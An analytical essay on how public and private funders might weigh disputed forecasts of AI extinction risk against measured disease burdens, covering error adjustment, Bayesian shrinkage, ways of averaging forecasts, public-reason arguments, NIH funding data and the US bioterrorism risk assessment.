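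A flaw rate of one in a thousand is fairly generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists of his day didn't know that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

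Particle accelerators provide a real case of the one-in-a-billion report. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, some people worried that it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. One analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow. They corrected this, and the estimated risk was even lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the later Large Hadron Collider, although nobody can be that sure of having made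 no mistake.

Independent arguments make a safety conclusion more reliable. If three arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The collider's safety analysis combined three such arguments: that any black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't evaporate could not lose their electric charge in the way a disaster would require, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

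### Confident forecasts about AI

Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the probability of AI extinction is one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is, the total probability is about 0.05%. That is 500 times the sceptic's figure, so one argument is not enough to dismiss the risk with great confidence. But it amounts to about 51,000 expected deaths a year, which is still fewer than measles causes. To reach the 0.6% at which AI extinction ranks equally with malaria, the sceptic would need to accept, for example, a 20% chance of a flaw and a 3% risk of extinction if there is one.

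The formula adjusts near-certain forecasts of extinction just as strongly. If an argument puts the probability at 99%, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 3% if it is, the overall probability is about 80%. The chance of avoiding extinction rises from 1% to about 20%.

The formula changes moderate forecasts much less. If there is a 20% chance that the AI experts' median of 3% rests on a bad argument, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is right in that case, the result is about 2.5%. The formula also suits a calculated probability better than one that a person states as an overall judgement. Someone who says 3% should already have allowed for the chance of being wrong, so a funder who applied the formula to that answer would allow for it twice.

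The hardest input to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what this probability was for the collider. Many of the arguments about AI could easily be wrong, so this probability can determine most of the overall estimate. A funder then needs some view of the risk that doesn't depend on the argument.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

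Statisticians call a view held before seeing new evidence a prior. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, uses priors to argue against funding whatever has the highest estimated value. He disputes, for example, the claim that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support because the stakes are so high.

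He begins with the example of restaurants, where three reviews averaging 5 stars are less impressive than 200 averaging 4.75, because three could easily be a fluke. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each giving the site's average score of 3.66. With that formula, three five-star reviews produce a rating of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce about 4.70.

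The equivalent for grants is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose grants are scored on a log₁₀ scale, where each extra point means ten times as much good per dollar. The typical grant scores 0, which is also the mean of the prior. The prior's standard deviation is 1, so about 95% of grants are between 100 times worse and 100 times better than the typical one. An applicant claims a score of 4, or 10,000 times the typical grant.

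If the estimate has an error of 0.5, its weight is 1/0.5² = 4 and the prior's is 1:

(1 × 0 + 4 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 3.2

If the error is 3, the estimate's weight falls to 1/9:

(1 × 0 + 1/9 × 4) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.4

A score of 3.2 is about 1,600 times the typical grant, and a score of 0.4 is about 2.5 times. Both scores are for the same claim, so they differ only because of how rough the estimate is.

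Karnofsky also applies the method to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to do enormous harm unless you hand over $10. Suppose, on an ordinary scale and with the same prior, that the claimed value and its error are both X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which beyond a certain point falls as the claim grows. It is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000.

Karnofsky objected in the comments on the post that *Probing the Improbable* gives an argument a fixed chance of being wrong, whereas he thinks the discount should grow as the claim gets more extravagant. Toby Ord replied that his paper was consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but that normal and log-normal priors were wrong for cases like these.

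*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is true of forecasts such as 3%, but a funder also needs to know the probability that its own grant will prevent the disaster, which may well be tiny. A critic quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) doubted that anyone could tell whether an AI risk charity cuts the odds of doom by one part in 10¹⁷ or by an unimaginably smaller amount. Karnofsky's adjustment applies mainly to the probability that a grant will prevent disaster.

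### When the prior has a heavier tail

The size of the adjustment depends heavily on how quickly the prior's probabilities fall as grants get better. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, the main reply to Karnofsky, notes that his normal prior makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Someone with that prior has practically ruled out an extraordinarily good grant before seeing any evidence.

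In the log₁₀ example, the normal prior implies that about one grant in 32,000 is at least 10,000 times as good as the typical one. If 1% of grants instead come from a wider distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the prior has a heavier tail and about one grant in 1,000 is that good. The table shows how this change affects the adjusted score and the expected value, which is an average over all the values the grant might have.

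| Evidence for a score of 4 | Adjusted score, normal prior | Expected value (typical grant = 1) | Adjusted score, heavier tail | Expected value (typical grant = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with an error of 0.5 | 3.2 | about 2,700 | 3.5 | about 8,600 |
| Estimate with an error of 3 | 0.4 | about 27 | 0.4 | about 160,000 |
| No estimate at all | 0 | about 14 | 0 | about 230 million |

The heavier tail barely changes the scores, but it gives the shaky estimate a higher expected value than the precise one, and a grant that nobody has assessed a higher expected value than either. These expected values come almost entirely from a remote chance that the grant is trillions of times better than the typical one. If the typical grant saves even one life, a grant that much better would save more people than exist. A funder that counts only people alive today therefore has to cut off the tail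 somewhere, and its conclusion will depend on the cutoff it chooses.

The reply also gives a reason to think the normal prior is too strict. Surveys costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. By a rough calculation, they saved about one expected life for every $10,000, not counting future generations. So protection against extinction can be cheap enough to compete with ordinary charity. This doesn't show that AI safety grants are equally good, because astronomers could find the asteroids and nobody can measure the risk from AI in the same way.

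A careful applicant may also have already lowered an estimate that looked too good to be true, in which case a funder who shrinks it again counts the same doubt twice. Karnofsky himself does not recommend applying the formula mechanically, because he thinks people can rarely quantify their priors well. In a commenter's example, the prior depends heavily on how widely costs are assumed to vary. If the cheapest 5% of charities treating a parasitic disease save a life for $100 or less, and a standard deviation in their costs is a factor of ten, the typical charity spends about $4,500 per life. If a standard deviation is a factor of about 1.8, the figure is about $260.

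GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that even a well-adjusted probability doesn't capture everything relevant to a decision. When two adjusted probabilities are equal, it recommends being more hesitant to act on the one whose underlying reasoning is less certain.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces another error. *The Optimizer’s Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that funders should expect the option they choose this way to fall short of its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose that ten grants are equally good and that each estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.54 too high on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. With three grants, it will be about 0.85 too high.

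The optimizer's curse is worst for options that are hard to estimate. Suppose a malaria grant and an AI grant would each save 100 lives. The funder knows the malaria figure exactly, but has only an unbiased estimate for AI, with a standard deviation of 50. It chooses AI only when that estimate is above 100, and the estimates above 100 average about 140. So when the funder chooses AI, the grant saves on average about 40 fewer lives than it expected, while a malaria grant saves as many as it expected.

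*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) warns that informal judgements are also prone to the optimizer's curse, because they too involve uncertainty and a search for the best option. Shrinking each estimate towards a suitable prior before comparing them removes the bias, if the prior is right. The calculations can still contain errors, however. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that a faulty simulation had produced wrong numbers in one figure of their own paper, although its general conclusion survived.

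### How to combine forecasts that disagree

A funder that wants one number from several forecasters has to decide how to average their forecasts. The table shows three ways of combining four forecasts of extinction caused by AI (0.01%, 0.38%, 3% and 12%), and what happens if one of the extreme forecasts changes.

| Method | Combined forecast | Expected deaths per year | If 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | If 12% becomes 50% |
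|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.8% | about 3.9 million | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| Median | 1.7% | about 1.7 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean | 0.6% | about 620,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The arithmetic mean adds the forecasts and divides by four. It is the right method if each forecaster has a different model of the world and each model has a one in four chance of being correct. But the highest forecast can dominate the result, and anyone can raise the mean by adding one person with a very high forecast to the panel.

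The geometric mean multiplies the four forecasts and takes the fourth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. It makes sense if all four people are estimating the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It is very sensitive to low forecasts, and a single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero. It can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If one person says 99% and another says 1%, the geometric mean is about 10% both for the event happening and for it not happening. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities avoids this, and for the four AI forecasts it gives almost the same answer, 0.63%.

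Using the median means assuming only that the middle of the panel is more trustworthy than its extremes. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are. This limits the effect of wild answers, but it would also limit the effect of one forecaster who had noticed something important.

The arithmetic mean has the strongest justification for calculating expected deaths if the four numbers are equally likely answers. These four aren't, because two of them mark the ends of a wide range, so giving each number a quarter of the weight is a large assumption. A funder should decide whose forecasts to include, and how much to trust them, before choosing a formula.

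### The "Dissolving AI risk" analysis

A dispute over an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, shows how the choice of average can change a risk estimate. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimated the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once somebody builds it, escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. It used a six-step argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which the catastrophe occurs only if every step happens. The essay surveyed 42 people about each step, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. When asked directly for the overall risk, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%, but the essay's headline figure was 1.6%.

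The essay got there by combining different people's answers to the six steps into many simulated forecasts and taking the geometric mean of the results. One low answer anywhere in the chain is enough to make a simulated forecast low, so low results are common. A simplified version with two steps shows the effect. If each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, and the steps are independent, there are four equally likely results:

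- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

In three of the four cases the risk is below 10%, and the geometric mean is 9%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, the same result we would get by using 50% for each step.

Critics said the essay had changed the kind of average it used, not the risk. The arithmetic mean of its simulated results was 9.65%, six times the headline figure, and they argued that this was the number to use when betting or spending money. The essay countered that any average hides the more important finding that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. It recommended spending more to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, which would be useful if research can tell the two apart early enough. But the critics pointed out that the same overall risk can be divided into "worlds" in many ways, and the division helps only if it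 separates things a funder can influence from things it can't.

The arithmetic mean also depends on whether the steps are independent. If the two steps in the simplified example always have the same probability, the risk is either 1% or 81%, and the arithmetic mean rises from 25% to 41%, while the geometric mean stays at 9%. People who are optimistic about one step in an argument about AI may well be optimistic about others, and combining different people's answers across steps removes that correlation.

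### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found that, under some conditions, extreme outcomes can make a cost-benefit analysis give an infinite answer. He presented this "dismal theorem" in 2009, mainly with climate change in mind. The theorem starts from model uncertainty, because analysts have to estimate from limited data how widely future outcomes could vary. When they allow for errors in that estimate, extreme outcomes become much more likely than a normal distribution would suggest.

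The theorem also depends on how much people value money when they have very little. Suppose that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time the world's consumption halves, and that each further halving is half as likely as the last. Each halving then adds twice as much as the previous one to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, and the total grows without limit. If each halving were a tenth as likely as the last, it would add 0.4 times as much as the previous one, and the total would be finite. When the total is infinite, cost-benefit analysis seems to imply that society should give up almost everything today for a little more protection.

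William Nordhaus, another economist known for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Someone who accepts the second condition would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a tiny chance of losing everything, and no society behaves like that. If the possible loss has a limit, the result is no longer infinite.

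Nordhaus's reply is decisive for a funder that counts only deaths among people alive today, because AI can't kill more than about 8 billion of them, however fat the tail. The problem returns if the funder also values an unlimited number of future people.

Economists studying AI have a similar problem at the other extreme. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for humanity would pay large sums to reduce even a low risk of extinction. If some risk remained, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that could replace all human labour. That preference can reverse if people keep benefiting from greater wealth without limit, because the gains from an AI-driven boom could then outweigh the loss from extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make extinction less likely. So the case against building such AI can depend on how much people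 would enjoy wealth that nobody has ever had, but the case for spending on safety depends on this much less.

### What AI risk models still lack

Some researchers are trying to replace overall judgements about AI risk with explicit models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes what 22 experts at a workshop thought these models still need. It focuses on misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on some ways people could lose control of AI systems.

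The models follow a tradition that began with a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Its engineers broke a disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. That works when people can list the ways a machine might fail, which is much harder for AI systems that do many kinds of tasks in unpredictable surroundings.

The most serious gap is that analysts cannot validate a model's probability of catastrophe, because there are no past AI catastrophes to test it against. They can test how much the probability changes when they vary the model's inputs, although a stable answer can still be wrong. They can also check single steps, for example by running a randomised trial of how much AI helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's assumption.

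Existing models also cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so workshop participants thought many of the models' estimates might be lower bounds. Most models assume their inputs are independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs, and there is seldom enough data to estimate how each pair is related. Most models also describe a single moment, while attackers, defenders and AI systems keep changing.

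Few experts understand both AI and the relevant danger, so some teams have asked language models to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that using AI systems to estimate the risk from similar systems is circular.

The participants didn't agree on the best structure for a model. They expected the field to need several, and there is no settled way to combine the results. Two models might give very different estimates of the damage AI will cause each year but rank safety measures in the same order. That ranking would be enough for a funder choosing between safety grants, but a funder comparing AI with malaria would need an estimate of the size of the risk. Even similar results from several models would be weak evidence if the models all used the same tests and the same few experts, because they could then share the same mistake.

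## Whether a public funder may act on contested probabilities

A public funder spends money that people must pay in tax, so it has to defend its decisions about AI risk even to those who think the forecasts are nonsense.

### The public-justification argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't defend such decisions. Their argument has four steps:

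1. A government may restrict people's freedom only for reasons that it can explain to them and that they could not reasonably reject.
2. If the reason is a probability, the government has to explain where the probability came from.
3. Nobody can explain the probabilities of AI extinction, because forecasters have no past cases, tested theory or relevant track record to point to.
4. So a government may not restrict people's freedom because of those probabilities.

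They point out that someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone a reason, because readers can ignore the odds, whereas people can't opt out of a policy.

Public reason, a tradition in political philosophy, starts from the idea that nobody has natural authority over anyone else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains. Sensible people will always disagree about religion, values and many factual questions where the evidence is complex, so laws need reasons that all of them could accept. John Rawls, the tradition's most influential defender, wanted citizens to rely on widely accepted truths and uncontroversial science, a standard that forecasts of AI extinction clearly don't meet.

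But Rawls applied the test only to fundamental matters, such as voting rights, basic liberties and the distribution of income. On other questions, he let citizens and legislators vote according to their own convictions. Other philosophers apply it whenever the state coerces anyone, which would include a ban on releasing AI models openly. So philosophers who accept public reason could disagree about whether it covers AI regulation.

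A government also doesn't always need everything the second step requires. Even if an official can't explain why the risk is 3%, they can explain that forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of eight and that the government wants to know who is right. Taxpayers can judge that reason without trusting any of the forecasts.

A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI would probably increase it. Placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom doesn't help a research funder, because spending money on heart disease is as much a choice as spending it on AI.

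### From restrictions to grants

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that requiring licences for some AI models would restrict freedom, but they don't extend this argument to grants or to paying for defences against AI risks. They call research funding an area where compromise is healthy, and they want more money for research on AI risks, especially for neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

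The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same authors, lists three features that make a policy harder to justify: responding to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricting people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal democratic process. A grant for research on AI extinction has the first feature but need not have the other two.

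Acting on contested probabilities is more complicated for a public funder, because paying taxes is compulsory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* quotes Rawls's remark that "political power is always coercive power". But if every grant needed a reason that no reasonable taxpayer could reject, governments would fund very little research.

Pamuk (2018), in *Justifying Public Funding for Science*, explains that Rawls initially grouped science with the arts, as things that justice doesn't require a state to provide. He wanted people to pay for them only in proportion to the benefit they received, and only if everyone approved of how the cost was divided. Someone who saw no value in AI safety research would then pay nothing towards it. Pamuk objects that people could lower their bill by understating how much they wanted a project, which would leave it underfunded.

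Rawls later accepted that voters could decide. The philosopher Brian Barry had given a good reason to let them, because people can subsidise each other's preferences by voting. Opera lovers help pay for a football stadium, for example, while football fans help pay for an opera house. As long as everyone is in the majority some of the time, they all get more of what they want.

On this view, the vote justifies the grant, and the forecast is only one of the arguments voters heard. A legislature could fund research on the risk of human extinction from AI even if many taxpayers thought the risk was zero. A health agency that moved part of its cancer budget to this research on its own initiative would have a much weaker defence, unless its legal mandate covered such risks.

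Pamuk adds that research, unlike opera, can change politics. Early climate researchers concentrated on causes and predictions, so research on adaptation lagged for years and governments had fewer options. AI grants could have a similar effect. If a funder pays mainly for research on extinction, legislators will learn more about extinction than about fraud or job losses, and they may use the findings to justify the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. But officials could then at least explain the evidence behind those restrictions.

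### Who bears the cost

Even a grant that voters approve can lead to deaths if the money would otherwise have gone to health research. Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, report that annual deaths from HIV/AIDS in the United States fell from 45,000 to 7,000 between 1995 and 2013. They credit much of the reduction in burden to drugs that came out of increased research spending. If NIH had spent that money elsewhere, nobody could have identified the patients who died as a result, and those patients would never have known that they had grounds for complaint.

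Narayanan and Kapoor's point that costly and uneven policies need more explanation applies to these patients too. A funder could hardly tell them that it cut their research because one group of forecasters gives AI a 3% chance of killing everyone, when another group says 0.38%. It could more easily defend a small programme to find out which figure is closer to the truth, or grants that would be worthwhile without any forecast.

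The second option is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Their examples include early warning systems, better screening of synthetic biology orders, and rewards for finding security flaws in hospital and school computer systems. Philosophers of public reason use the term "convergence" for cases where people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, someone who fears extinction and someone who fears only ransomware could both vote to protect hospital computers.

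A funder with a limited budget, though, has to compare each grant with the alternatives. Suppose a health grant would save 200 lives, and a hospital security grant would save 50 if the risk of AI extinction is negligible. Choosing the security grant would then save 150 fewer lives, unless it also made extinction less likely. With a world population of 8 billion, lowering the probability of extinction by about one in 53 million would make up the difference. Nobody could measure such a small change, so a funder that relied on it would be trusting the forecasts again.

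A funder can ignore the forecasts only when an AI-related grant does at least as much good as a health grant without counting any reduction in the risk of AI catastrophe. Some security and biosecurity grants might meet that standard, but research on controlling a superintelligent system almost certainly wouldn't, because most of its value depends on someone building one.

### Rewarding the largest claim

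Critics could also object that counting judged probabilities invites abuse. If a funder ranks problems by expected deaths and accepts any probability an expert states, an applicant can match malaria's death toll by naming a danger that would kill everyone and giving it a 1 in 13,000 chance per year. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out that figure would take about 39,000 years without a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people would ask for the evidence behind an 80% forecast of an alien landing, but a forecast of 1 in 13,000 may sound too modest for people to ask. Counting future generations would make exaggeration even more tempting.

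Earmarked money can attract exaggeration even when nobody doubts that the problem is real and epidemiologists can measure its burden. In 2016 the US government sharply increased funding for Alzheimer's research. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding*, report that some researchers then added references to Alzheimer's to barely related NIH grants. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about relabelling in AI too, and warn against presenting existing dangers such as bioterrorism as AI risks.

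The obvious reply is to set conditions on which forecasts count:

- *A stated method.* Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report totals.
- *Disclosed interests.* Safety researchers may gain funding from high forecasts, and AI companies may avoid regulation if forecasts are low, so both should declare what they stand to gain.
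- *Outside review.* The reviewers should be people who won't receive any of the money, and they should include sceptics.

These conditions would stop careless and dishonest claims more reliably than sincere ones. A group that honestly feared an alien invasion could describe its method and declare its interests, and reviewers would still need a reason to reject its forecast. To test the method, they could ask the group to apply it to several other dangers, including some that almost everyone considers absurd. If the resulting probabilities were all around 1 in 13,000, the method would be worthless.

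A funder could also decide in advance how much to spend on unprecedented dangers. Applicants would still have a reason to exaggerate risks to compete with each other, but exaggeration couldn't take money away from malaria. The possibility of abuse is a strong objection to accepting every forecast offered, but conditions like these make it much weaker.

### How much evidence is enough

A reviewer also has to decide how strong the evidence must be. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision always involves values, because evidence never proves a hypothesis. We should want much stronger evidence that a medicine is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the medicine could kill people. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

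To see how this works for a funder, suppose that a health grant saves 200 lives, while an AI safety grant of the same size saves 2,000 if the danger is real and none if it isn't. Wrongly choosing AI costs 200 lives, and wrongly choosing health costs 1,800. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the AI grant is the better choice when

*p* × 1,800 > (1 − *p*) × 200

which means that *p* has to be above 10%. The threshold changes with the number of lives the AI grant might save, and with how bad the funder thinks each mistake is:

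| Lives saved by the AI grant if the danger is real | Both mistakes equally bad per life | Neglecting patients twice as bad | Missing a real danger twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |

People who worry most about missing a catastrophe can use Rudner's argument to justify acting on weak evidence, while those who worry more about abandoning patients or losing the benefits of AI to needless regulation can use it to ask for stronger evidence. The argument doesn't settle which mistake is worse, but it does show that "there isn't enough evidence" is an incomplete objection until the critic says which decision the evidence is for. Someone could consistently think that a 1% risk justifies a grant but not a ban on open models, because a mistaken ban would probably do much more harm than a wasted grant.

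The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could leave the value judgements to others by reporting only probabilities. With AI forecasts, the forecasters could supply the probability and the funder could set the threshold for acting on it. But in 2000 Heather Douglas showed that values can affect the probability too. In her example, pathologists examined slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and some of the slides were ambiguous. Counting the doubtful ones as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does.

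Organisers of AI forecasts make similar choices when they decide whom to invite, how to word the question and which average to report. A funder that sees only the final number can't tell how much it depends on those choices.

Badano, in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, argues that scientists who advise policymakers have a duty to follow public reason. On that view, an adviser shouldn't pick the method that gives the highest risk estimate out of personal conviction about future generations, or the lowest out of personal enthusiasm for technology. When several methods are defensible, the adviser can report all their results.

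### How closely NIH funding follows burden

Supporters of AI safety research could argue that funders would be inconsistent if they excluded AI for having no measured burden, because they don't allocate money by disease burden now. NIH is the best test of whether funding follows burden, since researchers have compared its spending with disease burden for more than 25 years.

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) examined the National Institutes of Health's 1996 spending on 29 conditions. Diseases that caused the loss of more disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) tended to get more money, and differences in DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia were relatively well funded on each of several measures of burden. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, peptic ulcers and conditions affecting newborns received relatively little.

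The US Congress asked the Institute of Medicine to review how NIH set its priorities, and in 1998 the institute recommended giving more weight to disease burden. The recommendation seems to have had little effect. In *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, Gillum and colleagues (2011) found that disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) explained only 33% of the variation in NIH funding across diseases in 2006. AIDS got almost $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted, while depression got $719 million less. Conditions affecting newborns had moved from underfunded to overfunded.

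*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compared NIH funding for 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. A disease's funding in 2008 was strongly correlated with its funding in 2019 (0.88), but changes in its burden over that period had almost no correlation with changes in its funding (0.08).

| Study | Year of funding | Conditions | Main result |
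|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 1996 | 29 | DALYs explain 39% of the variation |
| Gillum and colleagues | 2006 | 29 | DALYs explain 33% |
| Sampat and colleagues | 2008 | 107 | Strong relationship with deaths and hospitalisations |
| Nimgaonkar and colleagues | 2017 | 38 | DALYs explain 31% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 2019 | 46 | DALYs explain 29%, and 2008 funding explains 88% |
| Carter and Gevorkian | 1996 to 2019 | 26 | DALYs explain 5% to 23%, depending on the year |

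Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) give the most favourable account of NIH. They studied many more diseases than the others did, and found that both of their measures of burden, deaths and hospitalisations, had a strong and statistically significant relationship with funding. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because the relationship Gillum and colleagues found was also highly significant, yet left two-thirds of the variation in funding unexplained. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* points out that the earlier analyses came before NIH had a consistent way to record spending by disease. But that probably doesn't explain the difference, because Gillum and colleagues got similar results when they used the new system.

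Carter and Gevorkian's figures are the lowest mainly because of their method. They compared each disease's share of funding directly with its share of burden, so a few large diseases can dominate the result. Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, so a doubling counts equally for small and large diseases. Without logarithms, DALYs would explain about 12% of the variation in their data instead of 29%. Carter and Gevorkian also left out HIV because including it made the relationship almost disappear.

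Ballreich and colleagues' study is better evidence that budgets change slowly than that burden has no influence on them. Once they took 2008 funding into account, burden no longer had a statistically significant effect. But controlling for 2008 funding also removes any influence burden had already had on that year's budget. Most diseases' share of the total burden also changed little in 11 years, which makes any response hard to detect. For some diseases whose share changed a lot, funding moved in the same direction. HIV's share of DALYs fell by 40% and its funding by 19%, while the share for drug use disorders rose by 58% and their funding by 25%.

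Even so, spending relative to burden differs hugely between diseases. Based on Ballreich and colleagues' figures for 2019, NIH spent about $7,300 for each DALY caused by HIV in the United States and about $22 for each DALY caused by COPD. The HIV figure is high partly because earlier research reduced the disease's burden. Carter and Gevorkian add that HIV research helped produce treatments for hepatitis C. Neither point shows that COPD should get so little funding.

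### Whether loose practice justifies an exception

These studies rule out one objection to funding AI safety research, that public funders pay only for problems with a measured burden. NIH doesn't work that way, and its officials Wolinetz and Rockey defended considering scientific opportunity as well as burden. If NIH had divided its 2019 spending on the 46 diseases strictly by US DALYs, COPD would have received about $1.6 billion instead of $112 million, and HIV about $130 million instead of $3 billion. NIH would also have had little reason to spend $196 million on malaria, which kills very few Americans.

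But NIH's existing departures from disease burden don't justify every other departure, since the same argument would support funding research on alien invasions. Whether an exception is justified depends on the reason for it. A funder might back a disease with a small burden because researchers are close to a cure, or because the results would help many other patients. It might also back one because the disease has effective lobbyists, or because it funded the same laboratories last year. The first two reasons could justify similar treatment for AI research with comparable prospects, but the last two are faults that a funder should avoid repeating.

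Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains much of the pattern, since the diseases most promising for research are unlikely to have stayed the same for 11 years. They suggest that established researchers and advocacy groups help keep the money where it is. Sampat and colleagues are more positive about outside pressure. They found some evidence that funding for clinical trials responds more to disease burden than other funding does, and suggest that these grants act as "safety valves" through which Congress and patient groups can push for particular priorities. Supporters of AI safety research could use the same political route, which would also give their grants a democratic mandate.

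Carter and Gevorkian want NIH to match its funding more closely to burden. If NIH did so by formula, it would have no money for AI safety, but it would also lose much of its basic research and its preparation for new epidemics. A better reform would require NIH to publish its reasons and evidence for every large departure from burden. This requirement would apply to AI safety funding, the HIV budget and the neglect of COPD. An applicant for AI funding could then argue that the danger is unusually large or that the research would be unusually informative, but not simply that other programmes had escaped scrutiny.

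NIH's record also suggests that funders should plan how a programme will end before they start it. NIH's budget for a disease in 2019 was much like its budget 11 years earlier, and Ballreich and colleagues found a similar pattern over 23 years for a smaller set of diseases. A funder can in theory stop renewing grants whenever the evidence changes, but one that started a programme because experts put the risk at 3% might still be paying for it long after those experts had lowered their estimate to 0.3%. To prevent that, it could set an end date and announce at the start which findings would justify renewal.

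## How public bodies have funded against threats with no recorded deaths

Governments already pay to prepare for disasters that have killed few people or none. The best-documented case began in the United States in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people. Officials then had to decide how much to spend preparing for attacks that could kill many thousands, with no burden figures on which to base the decision.

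### The US bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, so that the government could decide which defences to fund first. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the first assessment, completed in 2006. DHS ranked 28 biological agents, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax, by combining the probability of an attack with its likely consequences.

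The analysts drew event trees, diagrams of the possible steps from a terrorist's decision to attack to the resulting deaths. Dozens of biological weapons experts gave subjective probabilities for the steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 10% chance of targeting an underground railway, a 20% chance of choosing anthrax and a 5% chance of obtaining it. The chance of that attack is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1%. If it would kill 50,000 people, it adds 50 expected deaths to the risk from anthrax. Adding up all the branches gives a total number of expected deaths, much like the average annual loss from pandemics.

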